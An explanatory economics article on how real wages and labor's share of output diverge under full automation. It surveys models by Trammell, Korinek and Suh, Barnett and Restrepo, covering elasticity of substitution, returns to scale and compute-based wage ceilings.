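# Real wages and labor's share of output as measures of human economic standing

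## How wages can rise while labor's share falls

The real wage and the labor share are the two standard measures of how workers fare. The real wage is pay per worker or per hour, adjusted for prices, so it measures what pay can buy. The labor share is the fraction of a country's output or income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other property. In developed countries, the capital share has ranged from 20 to 40 percent, according to Trammell and Patel in *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

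For much of the twentieth century, economists could treat real wages and labor's share of output as nearly interchangeable measures. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called the steadiness of the labor share in Britain and the United States "a bit of a miracle" (Karabarbounis 2023, *Perspectives on the Labor Share*). When the share is steady, the wage grows at the same rate as output per worker. Full automation, a state in which machines can produce everything people consume at lower cost than human labor, would end that steadiness. Several economic models of full automation predict that the real wage will rise while the labor share falls toward zero. Whether people in such an economy would be in a strong or a weak position depends on which measure better tracks their leverage, meaning their ability to change what others do by withholding work, spending, investing, voting or revolting.

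The labor share depends partly on how statisticians divide income between labor and capital. Karabarbounis notes that an Uber driver earns one sum for driving and for supplying the car, and tax authorities see only the total, so statisticians have to guess how much of it is pay. Nearly all the value that housing produces counts as capital income, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Small differences in the labor share still amount to a lot of money. Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* puts one percentage point of US national income at about $300 billion a year, or nearly $2,000 per worker.

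### The identity

Let *w* be the average real wage, *L* the number of workers, *Y* total output and λ the labor share. Total pay is *w* × *L*. By the definition of the labor share, total pay is also λ × *Y*. Setting the two equal and dividing by *L* gives

*w* = λ × (*Y*/*L*)

The wage equals the labor share times output per worker. This is an accounting identity, so it holds for any technology and any degree of competition, as long as pay and output are adjusted with the same price index.

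If output per worker grows by a factor *g* while the labor share shrinks by a factor *s* (*s* = 2 when the share halves), the new wage is *g*/*s* times the old one. So the wage rises whenever *g* is larger than *s*, however small the share becomes.

If labor's share fell from 55 percent, roughly today's US level, to 5 percent, it would shrink by a factor of 55/5 = 11. Output per worker would then have to grow 11-fold to keep the average real wage unchanged. The table starts at $100,000 only to keep the numbers round.

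| | Start | Output per worker ×20 | Output per worker ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Labor share | 55% | 5% | 5% |
| Real wage | $55,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Owners' income, per worker | $45,000 | $1,900,000 | $950,000 |

With twentyfold growth, the wage rises to about 1.8 times its original level, while owners' income rises to 42 times its original level. With tenfold growth, the wage falls by 9 percent.

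The same relation holds for yearly growth rates. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (Bernstein 2026) gives the percentage change in the labor share as pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. If pay rises 4 percent, prices 2.5 percent and productivity 2.5 percent, real pay rises 1.5 percent and the labor share falls 1 percent, or about half a percentage point.

### Why the share and output move together

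An identity can't settle whether a falling share is good or bad for wages, because the share and output usually change for the same reason. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, separate two effects. A lower labor share directly reduces the wage because workers receive less of what is produced. But a technology that lowers the share may also raise output enough to increase the wage. The wage is zero when the share is zero, and it can reach its maximum at a share between zero and one. They estimate that twelve industrialized countries are all above that wage-maximizing share, so further automation would raise average wages. The estimate is fragile because their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, and the result can change depending on whether capital is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars.

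The mechanism is better supported, and other models share it. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation both raises the wage and lowers the labor share across the whole range of plausible settings, because output grows faster than the wage. But Autor and Kausik add that if the share falls because firms have gained market power, wages fall too, since there is no extra output to compensate.

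How far the share falls depends largely on how readily firms replace labor with capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which capital per worker rises when wages go up 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. Suppose capital becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labor. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use about 5 percent more capital per worker. That doesn't make up for the lower price, so spending on capital falls relative to wages and the labor share rises. With an elasticity of 1.5, firms use about 15 percent more capital per worker, so spending on capital grows relative to wages and the labor share falls. Capital and labor are called gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

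Published estimates of the elasticity run from about 0.5 to 1.5, so they fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Karabarbounis calls it one of the most controversial parameters in economics and uses an example to show why it is so hard to measure. An industry has two firms, one that uses only workers and one that uses only machines, and neither can substitute one for the other. Yet if the machines improve, customers move to the second firm and the industry's labor share falls, just as if a single firm had replaced workers with machines. A study of individual firms would miss this. He also points out that when machines take over tasks that only people could do before, the labor share falls whatever the elasticity.

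Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs double. Output doubles under constant returns, more than doubles under increasing returns, and less than doubles under decreasing returns. Most models assume constant returns in labor and capital, on the reasoning that duplicating every worker and factory would duplicate the output. The usual reason for doubt is that natural resources such as land can't be doubled, so as an economy fills up with robots, each additional robot or person may have less to work with and add less. Specialization has the opposite effect, since a larger economy can support narrower and more productive trades. Returns to scale can be decisive for wages, because crowding limits how much an extra worker adds.

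Explosive growth means growth many times faster than today's, usually defined as 30 percent a year or more. At 30 percent, an economy doubles in under three years. If output per worker grew at that rate while real wages grew by an ordinary 2 percent a year, then after ten years wages would be 22 percent higher, but labor's share of output would have fallen from 55 percent to below 5 percent.

### What both measures leave out

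The real wage and the labor share are both averages or totals, so they don't show who gains. Bernstein points out that the labor share can rise because the highest earners pull ahead while low earners fall behind. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a few star entertainers could hold up the labor share of an automated economy while everyone else's wages dwindled as a fraction of output.

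People also have income that isn't pay. Workers collect dividends and interest, and many own their homes. Retired people may earn nothing from work and still live comfortably on pensions and savings. Karabarbounis thinks the labor share may be a poor proxy for inequality because laborers and capitalists are not separate groups of households. A broader measure is the human share, the fraction of all income or spending that reaches people, whether through wages, property or government transfers.

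An example from Karabarbounis shows how the labor share and the human share can differ. An economy produces $100 of output. Firms pay $60 to workers and make $40 in profit. They pay $20 of that profit to households as dividends and spend the other $20 on new capital goods. The labor share is 60 percent, and the human share is 80 percent if it counts only the money that reaches households. He would object to leaving out the last $20, since it buys equipment that makes the shareholders richer later. That objection is sound for ordinary firms, but it gets weaker the longer firms put their profits into more machines without paying anything out. If households owned every machine and received all the profits, the human share would be 100 percent even with a labor share of zero. The human share doesn't measure how evenly people divide that income.

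### Four kinds of leverage

Income is different from leverage, which comes in several forms. *Extreme power concentration* draws on the sociologist Michael Mann, who divides power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. People can convert one kind into another, but often only with difficulty. A powerful FBI official, for example, may have no way of becoming rich. A narrower division into four kinds is more useful for comparing wages with labor's share.

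Withholding work means striking, quitting or turning down a job. Absolute income affects how long workers can strike, since a household with savings can go without pay for months and one at subsistence can't. Labor's share matters because an employer who gets most output from machines loses less output when workers strike. The share is only a rough guide to that loss. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny fraction of national income but can ground every plane in the country, because nobody else can do their job at short notice. Under full automation machines can do every job, so workers' threat to stop gives them little bargaining power even if their pay has risen.

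Absolute income matters because a factory will make shoes for anyone who covers the cost, so a family whose real income doubles can buy twice as many, however rich other people have become. But relative income matters for things in fixed supply, such as beachfront land, which go to the highest bidder. It can also matter for what Forethought calls contest goods, such as lawyers, armies and political persuasion, where the result depends on how much each side spends compared with the other. In the twentyfold example above, workers could spend nearly twice as much on a lawsuit as before, while owners could spend 42 times as much as before. A bigger budget does not help in every contest, though. Once both sides in a court case have competent lawyers, the evidence may decide it, whereas in a war the larger force may win almost every time.

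Steering investment means deciding what gets built, by buying shares and voting them, by lending, or by running a business. Absolute income matters because people must earn more than they need to live on before they can own anything. But shareholders' voting power depends on the fraction of the company they own. If a person's 1 percent stake doubles in value while the company grows twentyfold by selling new shares to others, the stake falls to 0.1 percent. Two people with the same income could also have very different control over investment, depending on how they receive that income. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank ways of sharing the gains from artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how much control they give. A universal basic income gives people cash, but their only influence over firms is their vote for the politicians who tax and regulate those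 firms. With a state wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder. Giving shares directly to citizens lets them cast those votes themselves.

People hold political power through votes, taxes and revolt. Each citizen has one vote regardless of income, so formally neither real wages nor labor's share affects voting power. In practice, higher absolute income helps people organize by giving them schooling, free time and secure food. Labor's share matters most through taxes. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy, skilled and reasonably content, and that reason weakens as the tax base moves to capital. The success of a revolt depends on the balance of force, and the side with more resources can hire more soldiers or, in time, buy more drones.

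### The absolute and the relative view

The absolute view judges people's standing by what they can have and do, so a richer person is better off whatever happens to anyone else. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of this view on behalf of Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They accept that wages may collapse, but their claim is about income from all sources, so on their view even the real wage matters only while most people live on it. Over the past century, public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10 percent of GDP to between 15 and 35 percent, much of it for people who can't easily work. They calculate that if output rose tenfold and US tax revenue kept pace, the government could pay everyone aged 18 or over more than $150,000 a year.

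Trammell and Ho also deny that the rich could block this redistribution. If wealth bought that much political power, the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago, yet most rich countries have them. In their account, redistribution can last because each wealthy citizen pays taxes that fund the courts, and the courts make the other wealthy citizens pay. None of this requires anyone to need the recipients' labor, and rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people without needing theirs.

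On the relative view, power is a relation between people, so it can't be measured by one person's income alone. *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that the power of the rich lies in their ability to pay others to do what they want. This power would remain even if a country banned political donations, restricted lobbying, and made sure that everyone had enough to live well, because it is part of what owning wealth means. *Dominant capital is much more powerful than you think* (2021) reaches a similar position from the behavior of investors, who judge their success by whether they earn more than others.

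The relative view also implies that material comfort may not last. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* grants that governments could pay everyone a generous income from the wealth AI creates, but warns that states and companies would lose any incentive to care about people and that existing differences in power would become permanent. Trammell and Ho set out the historical argument behind this worry, though they suspect it is too fatalistic. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, when employers needed skilled workers, and city life and literacy made it easier for them to strike if they were refused the vote. If those conditions disappear, democracy may eventually disappear too, and a basic income would then last only as long as the people who control the machines chose to keep paying it.

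## Simple models of full automation: when wages rise, stall or fall

Almost every economic model of full automation predicts much higher output and a much lower labor share, which leaves open whether wages rise or fall. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Philip Trammell (2025) works out which assumptions make wages rise and which make them fall.

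Let *K* be capital, *L* labor, and *A* and *B* measures of technology. Doubling *B* raises output as much as doubling the number of workers would, and doubling *A* raises it as much as doubling the number of machines would. Trammell lets *AK* grow very large, keeps *B* fixed, and assumes that workers earn their marginal product, the output that one more worker adds. Some market power among employers or workers wouldn't change the direction of the results, as long as the wage stays within some fixed fraction or multiple of the marginal product.

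### Rising wages with a vanishing share

One simple production function that allows full automation is

*Y* = (√(*AK*) + √(*BL*))²

Machines can produce everything here, since output is *AK* even if nobody works. But the square expands to *AK* + *BL* + 2√(*AK* × *BL*), and the last term is the extra output from using people and machines together. This term grows as machines are added, so each worker adds more to output.

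With *B* and *L* both equal to 1, the wage is 1 + √(*AK*). When *AK* rises from 100 to 10,000, output rises about 84-fold, from 121 to 10,201, and the wage rises about 9-fold, from 11 to 101. The labor share falls from 9.1 percent (11/121) to 1 percent.

In the same example, workers in the richer economy earn nine times as much but have less leverage from withholding work. If everyone stopped working at *AK* = 100, output would fall from 121 to 100, a loss of 17 percent. At *AK* = 10,000, it would fall from 10,201 to 10,000, a loss of 2 percent.

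A general rule covers all functions of this type, which economists call CES functions because they have a constant elasticity of substitution. Write ε for the elasticity and ρ for (ε − 1)/ε. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey that they revised in September 2025, give the function and its wage as

*Y* = (*a*(*AK*)^ρ + (1 − *a*)(*BL*)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*w* = (1 − *a*) × *B*^ρ × *L*^(ρ−1) × *Y*^(1−ρ)

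where *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. If *B* and *L* are fixed, only the last factor in the wage can change. Since 1 − ρ equals 1/ε, the wage is proportional to *Y*^(1/ε). It therefore grows at output's growth rate divided by the elasticity, and the labor share shrinks at the rest of output's growth rate. The formula also holds for elasticities below 1, but then output soon reaches a ceiling and growth stops. Above 1 there is no ceiling, so the rule can describe the long run.

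With an elasticity of 2, as in the example above, if output grows 30 percent a year, the wage grows by a factor of √1.3, or 14 percent a year. (Dividing 30 by 2 gives 15, slightly too high because of compounding.) The labor share shrinks by 12 percent a year. After 20 years of such growth, output would be 190 times as large and wages 14 times as high, and the labor share would have fallen from 55 percent to 4 percent.

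| Elasticity | Wage growth per year | Change in labor share per year | Years for wages to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 19% | −8% | 4 |
| 2 | 14% | −12% | 5 |
| 5 | 5% | −19% | 13 |
| 20 | 1.3% | −22% | 53 |
| Perfect substitutes | 0% | −23% | never |

*Output grows 30 percent a year in every row.*

The labor share collapses quickly in most of these rows, so the elasticity mainly determines how much workers gain in absolute terms. Nobody knows what the elasticity would be after full automation, because today's estimates come from economies where factories still need people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that the elasticity may not be stable, partly because it isn't always coherent to add up very different machines into a single amount of capital.

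### Machines that build machines

The rule assumes rapid output growth, which in Trammell and Korinek's survey comes from machines that can make more machines without additional workers.

Today machines need people to produce output. With an elasticity of 0.5, output equals 1/(1/*AK* + 1/*BL*). If *B* and *L* are again 1, raising *AK* from 100 to 10,000 now raises output by only 1 percent, because output can never exceed 1 however many machines there are. An economy like this can keep growing only if it gets more workers or makes each one more productive. Developed countries have raised productivity per worker by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

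If machines are perfect substitutes for people, output is *AK* + *BL*, where *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose *A* is 2, the economy invests 20 percent of its output, and 10 percent of machines wear out each year. Once labor's contribution is negligible, the stock of machines grows by 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3, or 30 percent a year, and output grows at the same rate. This explosive growth requires no improvement in technology. If *A* also rises, growth speeds up, so the stock of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

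A scarce natural resource slows this down, but perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at under 5 percent. If that share stays at 5 percent, full automation raises the capital share from 33 to 95 percent. In their formula, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by one minus the capital share. If technology progresses by 1 percent a year, growth would rise from 1.5 to 20 percent a year.

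Explosive growth doesn't require labor's share to vanish. Machines might build other machines unaided while people remained necessary for making consumer goods. If the elasticity in consumer goods were exactly 1, labor's share of their value would stay constant while consumption grew rapidly. Trammell and Korinek note this technical possibility but set it aside because it depends on that exact value. Automating research without automating production would probably also leave labor with a positive share, but the effect on growth is less certain. One estimate they cite implies that automated research alone couldn't sustain exponential growth with a constant population, though the returns to research look much higher in semiconductors and software.

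Measured GDP may not show the acceleration. In a companion post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) argues that GDP growth could slow after full automation when new goods appear.

### Perfect substitutes: the wage stalls

When output is *AK* + *BL*, one more worker adds *B* to it regardless of the number of machines. So the wage is *B*, and it stalls if *B* stops growing.

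This contradicts the common intuition that no one would pay a person a decent wage if a robot could do the same job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell answers that a kilowatt-hour that can do a day's work is worth a day's work, so under constant returns to scale its price rises and the owners of power plants get rich. Cheap robots in a single industry would lower wages there, because that industry's product would become cheap relative to everything else. When robots enter every industry at once, the effect resembles a larger population. In such a model, immigrants with the same mix of skills as the natives don't change the average wage once investment has supplied them with equipment.

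Machines may never be perfect substitutes for workers, because customers sometimes care who does the work. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services, and point out that total spending on horses and sailboats has fluctuated since engines replaced them but has not approached zero. The example of horses is not very reassuring for workers, but even slight complementarity matters in these models. In the table above, wages double every 53 years at an elasticity of substitution of 20.

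### At what level would wages stall?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, conclude that wages would collapse to a low level. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a limit that rises over time. The tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so a shortage of any one holds back output.

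At first, automation helps workers because machines take over simple tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and plentiful capital raises output. But each newly automated task pushes workers into a smaller set of human-only tasks, where they become less scarce. Eventually there are too few of these tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to do work that machines can also do, and competition brings every wage down to what one unit of capital earns. With a fixed capital stock, this happens when the automated fraction of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is capital and *L* is labor. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor and 61 percent of tasks automated, so the critical level is 82 percent.

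More capital raises that level, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Wages can rise forever if some tasks are always too complex for machines and automation is slow enough. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the limit is 18 percent of the remaining tasks per year. In their simulation of a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse, then start rising again around the ninth year, after investment has caught up.

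Once machines can do every task, investment can no longer keep wages from falling. With unlimited capital, the highest possible wage in their formula is 50 when machines can do 90 percent of tasks and 5,000 when they can do 99 percent, but at 100 percent the wage is 0.5. In the scenario where machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while output eventually grows at 18 percent a year. The starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.4, so wages end nearly two-thirds below where they started.

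Trammell calls the calculation of that final level misguided, and reports that Korinek agreed in discussion that nothing in particular justifies the method behind it. The survey that Trammell and Korinek wrote together repeats the objection, which is that today's data can't determine the wage under a different production function. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. If the weight on labor and *B* are both multiplied by 10, the two changes cancel because the exponent is negative, and the formula fits today's economy exactly as well as before. Under perfect substitution the exponent is +1, so the changes compound and the predicted wage is 100 times higher. Korinek and Suh in effect choose between the two versions by assuming that a unit of labor and a unit of capital accomplish the same amount in any automated task.

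This objection refutes the prediction that wages must end up lower than today's. It doesn't undermine their account of the race or the initial rise in wages, which Trammell and Korinek call robust.

The price of a robot that can do one person's work may be a better guide to the final level of wages. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which capital can be either robots or the equipment that workers use. If equipment would earn a third of income without robots, firms start building robots once equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot. If a robot costs $400,000, investment keeps raising wages until each worker has $200,000 of equipment. After that, new capital is split between robots and equipment for them, so it no longer raises the wage. Wages therefore climb further before stalling when robots are expensive. Halving the price of a robot lowers the level at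 which wages stall by about a fifth, unless general productivity rises by about a quarter. Full automation in this model doesn't require a breakthrough as long as such robots could be built at some price, because rising wages eventually make them worth building.

### Crowding: the wage falls

Wages fall as machines are added if the economy has decreasing returns to scale. Trammell's example is *Y* = √(*AK* + *BL*). With *B* and *L* equal to 1, the wage is 0.5 when there are no machines, 0.05 at *AK* = 100 and 0.005 at *AK* = 10,000. Increasing returns from specialization have the opposite effect. If output is (*AK* + *BL*)², each added machine raises the wage.

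The table gives Trammell's results for the wage when *AK* becomes very large.

| Returns to scale | Gross but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Unclear | Falls |
| Constant | Rises | Unclear (equals *B*) |
| Increasing | Rises | Rises |

The square root greatly overstates crowding today, since it implies that owners of land and other fixed resources receive half of all income. If they receive 5 percent instead, the exponent on (*AK* + *BL*) is 0.95. Once machines do nearly all the work, each tenfold increase in *AK* lowers the wage by only 11 percent, which a 12 percent improvement in general technology would offset.

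A 5 percent resource share also helps resolve the "unclear" cell for decreasing returns. Trammell and Korinek show that wages in such an economy keep rising if the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is below one divided by the resource share. At 5 percent, the threshold is 20. Trammell thinks the gains from specialization are also weak, because opening trade between similar countries adds little to their output. He concludes that constant returns are a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's.

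Crowding can also occur if buildings and factories grow more slowly than AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* treats AI capital as separate from physical capital. It finds that more AI lowers the labor share if the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is above 1, and raises the wage if that elasticity is below one divided by physical capital's share of income. With that share at 0.33, the second threshold is about 3, so the wage rises and the labor share falls when the elasticity is between 1 and 3. In the calibrated model, which uses an elasticity of 2, a 10 percent increase in AI capital raises output by 1.38 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, and lowers the labor share by 1.03 percent, or about half a percentage point.

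The upper threshold depends on holding physical capital fixed, so that more AI has to share the same buildings. If physical capital grew in proportion, the wage would rise at any finite elasticity, as in the table above. It is unclear whether the elasticity between labor and AI exceeds the lower threshold, because direct estimates are scarce. Most of the estimates the paper cites for capital in general are below 1, so labor's share would rise if AI behaved like other capital. An elasticity of 2 is therefore a cautious assumption for showing that wages rise, but not for showing that labor's share falls.

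### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, argues that crowding could lower wages in both the short and the long run. An AGI that can do any job adds to the supply of labor. Computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be an enormous project. If AGIs multiply faster than the infrastructure they use, each additional worker has less to work with and adds less output. In a standard model where labor earns two-thirds of income, ten times as much labor with the same capital would cut the wage by 54 percent.

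Barnett considers this short-run argument imprecise and potentially misleading, because AGIs could also build infrastructure and do research. Wages may well rise while technology is improving quickly. The long-run argument is that technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, land and energy become the constraint, as farmland was before the Industrial Revolution.

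In that earlier world, wages had a floor. If pay fell below what people needed to survive, the population shrank and labor became scarce again. AGIs would remove this floor, since their numbers could keep growing as long as their work paid for their energy. Land that grows food could instead hold computers, and a person's wage might no longer buy enough to eat. Comparative advantage implies that people and AGIs can both gain from trade, but it doesn't set a minimum on what people earn.

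How soon this could happen depends on whether natural resources keep their small share of income. If that share stays at 5 percent and technology doesn't improve, the machine economy would have to grow 10^20-fold to cut the wage to a tenth. But if nothing can replace land or energy, their share will rise as machines multiply, and wages will fall much sooner. Food is a special problem because it needs land. Even with a constant 5 percent share, a tenfold increase in machines that substitute perfectly for workers reduces the amount of land a day's wage can rent to about a tenth. People could therefore fall below subsistence while the average wage, measured against all goods, had hardly changed.

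These limits seem distant. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. That is consistent with Barnett's long-run argument, but it makes a collapse in wages from resource limits within a couple of decades less plausible. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Both figures are judgments rather than results of the model, and they allow for regulations that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to hire people. They cover only wages, and Barnett expects that people could live well on other income, as Barnett and colleagues later argued at more length.

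### When capital moves away from workers

Wages can fall even under constant returns with imperfect substitutes, the case in which they seemed sure to rise. That result assumes that all capital is alike. Trammell divides production into a sector that uses only machines and a sector where people work with equipment, and lets investors choose between them:

*Y* = *A*(1 − *z*)*K* + (*zK*)^α × (*BL*)^(1−α)

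Here *z* is the fraction of capital that goes into equipment for workers, and α is equipment's share of income in the sector that employs people. A unit of capital in the machine-only sector earns *A*. No investor will buy a truck for a human driver if the same money would earn more in a robot factory. As *A* rises, workers' equipment has to earn more to be worth buying, so workers keep only the most productive tools.

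If α is one-third, the wage is proportional to *B*/√*A*. When robot technology becomes four times as productive and nothing else changes, workers end up with one-eighth as much equipment and half the wage. Trammell and Korinek call technology that has this effect labor-depleting. In general, wages rise only if *B* grows more than α/(1 − α) times as fast as *A*, which here means more than half as fast. Trammell and Korinek also expect most innovation after full automation to go into making capital more productive, because capital would be plentiful and no longer limited by labor. That would make the condition for rising wages hard to meet.

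This may be a more serious threat to wages than a shortage of land, since it doesn't depend on a physical limit and could begin as soon as robots offered high returns. In the discussion under the post, Trammell gives it as a reason for perhaps being more pessimistic about wages than Barnett. It would still require investors to have a more profitable use for their money than equipping workers. If robots and people use the same roads, factories and power lines, investment in those still helps both.

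### Different workers, different wages

All these models have a single wage. When people have different skills and can't change occupation, the average wage can rise while most people's pay falls. Trammell gives an example in which machines complement one group of workers slightly and replace another perfectly. Pay in the complementary group rises with the number of machines. Pay in the replaceable group is fixed at whatever that group's own technology allows, which could be below its old wage. The replaceable group could include almost everyone.

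Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find a similar split well before full automation. In their model, human labor produces AI, and wages diverge as AI becomes more productive. Wages grow faster than GDP for workers who help to build AI and can also work elsewhere, such as machine learning engineers, because other employers have to compete with the AI industry for them. Wages grow in line with GDP for workers who use AI in their jobs without competing against it, such as doctors and teachers. Workers whose jobs AI can do equally well, such as translators and customer service staff, earn only what the equivalent AI would cost, so their wages fall in absolute terms even though the economy is growing.

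While firms are still replacing workers, the ratio between engineers' and translators' wages depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group. A translator who became an engineer would earn more. But even if many did, the ratio would stay the same, because the AI industry would absorb the extra engineers and the price of AI would still set the remaining translators' wage.

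## Restrepo's model of an economy run on compute

In some simple models of full automation, wages grow without limit because machines are imperfect substitutes for people. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo instead derives that no worker can earn more than the value of the compute that would do the same work. Compute is the economy's stock of computing capacity, measured in operations per second. Restrepo is a Yale economist who studies automation and has sat on the AI company Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. In his model, total wages end up higher than in an economy without AGI, but labor's share of output goes to zero.

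### The two premises

Output comes from completing many different tasks. One person completes one unit of a task per unit of time, and a computer system can complete the same unit with α units of compute, where α differs between tasks. If *L* people and *Q* units of compute work on a task, the amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

Restrepo defines AGI to mean that α is finite for every task and eventually settles at a final value. Compute can then do any kind of work, though a task that takes an enormous amount of it might be cheaper to leave to people. For physical work, computers control machines, and "compute" stands for a bundle of computing power and energy. For social tasks, Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for any lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and he doubts that many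 patients would insist on a human.

The other premise is that total compute is finite at any moment but grows without bound. Restrepo bases this on history (capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007) and doesn't model who builds the computers or why.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't protect workers

A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task done, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, logistics, science and national security. A task is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both its amount and its value stay limited. His examples are crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics.

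In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their podcast, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss the paper, and Benzell equates bottlenecks with gross complements. The paper's definition is broader. With any constant elasticity of substitution, even 20, the value of a fixed amount of human work rises forever as output grows, so the work counts as a bottleneck. This rising value makes wages grow without limit in Trammell's example, but in Restrepo's model it also eventually makes the work worth automating.

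Restrepo's main result is that computers end up doing every bottleneck task. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used to explain why countries gain from specializing. In slides for a conference talk, Restrepo explains why AI that is better at everything would not make only bread and leave wine to people. Bread production would then keep growing with compute, while wine production would stay fixed. If people need both, wine would become so valuable that moving some compute into winemaking would raise output. Ricardo's example implies only that at least one of two countries specializes. A much larger country makes both goods and sets their relative price, which the small country takes as given.

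### Why the wage has a ceiling

Suppose each unit of output takes one unit of farming and one of nursing, and each of ten people can do one unit of either job. Without computers, five people farm and five nurse, so output is 5 and each person earns 0.5.

Now suppose a computer system needs 1 unit of compute to do one person's farming and 4 units to do one person's nursing. A unit of output then takes 5 units of compute, so each unit of compute is worth 0.2 units of output. Someone who nurses frees 4 units of compute for other uses and earns 0.8. Farming would free only 1 unit and pay 0.2, so all ten people nurse. With 1,000 units of compute, output is (1,000 + 10 × 4)/5 = 208, and labor's share is 8/208, or 3.8 percent. With 10,000 units, output is 2,008 and the wage is still 0.8, so labor's share is 0.4 percent.

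The general derivation takes the same steps. Multiplying the task equation by α gives α*X* = *Q* + α*L*, so a person working on a task is equivalent to α units of compute. Once computers do some of every task, the economy can shift compute freely between tasks, and all that matters is the pooled total of compute and people. Under constant returns to scale, doubling the pool doubles output, so

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *C*)

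where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *A* is what one unit of it produces, and *C* is the compute it would take to replace everyone. Before AGI, people and computers may have multiplied each other's output. Now their contributions simply add up. Each person chooses the task with the highest α among those they can do, and earns *A* × α. An employer who had to pay more would buy the compute instead.

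The wage doesn't fall to zero, because compute never becomes free. One more unit of compute still produces *A* however much there already is, as with the kilowatt-hour in Trammell's argument.

Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but it pays less than *A* × α, since otherwise it would be worth automating. Restrepo suggests that much of today's work could survive like this while compute goes to fusion energy or asteroid defense. Those jobs would be safe from automation because the large supply of workers would keep pay low.

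The wage ceiling can rise if technology improves. When Restrepo lets AI do research as well, a technology level *Z* multiplies the whole production function, so the wage becomes *Z* × *A* × α. Technology grows at the same rate as compute divided by β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If compute grows 10 percent a year and β is 2, technology and wages grow about 5 percent a year and output about 15 percent, while labor's share shrinks by about 10 percent a year. Restrepo's conclusion that supplementary work won't bring rising wages therefore holds only when technology is constant, but labor's share falls toward zero in either case.

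### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages with AGI are at least as high as in an economy with no compute. Suppose a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before. Under constant returns, they would produce 1 percent of the old total wages. The rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which is 1 percent of the new total wages. In a competitive economy no rearrangement can raise output, so the zone can't produce more than the rest of the economy loses, and the new total wages must be at least as large as the old. The proof doesn't require anyone to move, just as nobody in the farming and nursing example would give up 0.8 to earn 0.5.

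The guarantee applies to total wages, not to each worker's wage. Suppose five of the ten people can only farm, the other five can only nurse, and each earned 0.5 before AGI. If each farmer then earns 0.2 and each nurse 0.8, total wages are still 5, but the farmers have lost more than half their income.

Whether workers gain from full automation also depends on the starting point, and today's economy already runs partly on computers. In *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from a move from partial to full automation. The example supports them. If computers can farm but not nurse, and compute is plentiful, all ten people nurse and earn 1 each. Once computers can also nurse, the wage falls to 0.8. This is more than the 0.5 people would earn in an economy without computers, as the theorem requires, but less than they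 earned just before.

A zone that copied today's economy would need its share of today's compute as well as workers. If compute is worth no more after AGI than it is now, the argument still works and total wages can't fall below today's. If compute has become more valuable, the rest of the economy loses more by giving some to the zone, and the argument no longer rules out a fall in total wages.

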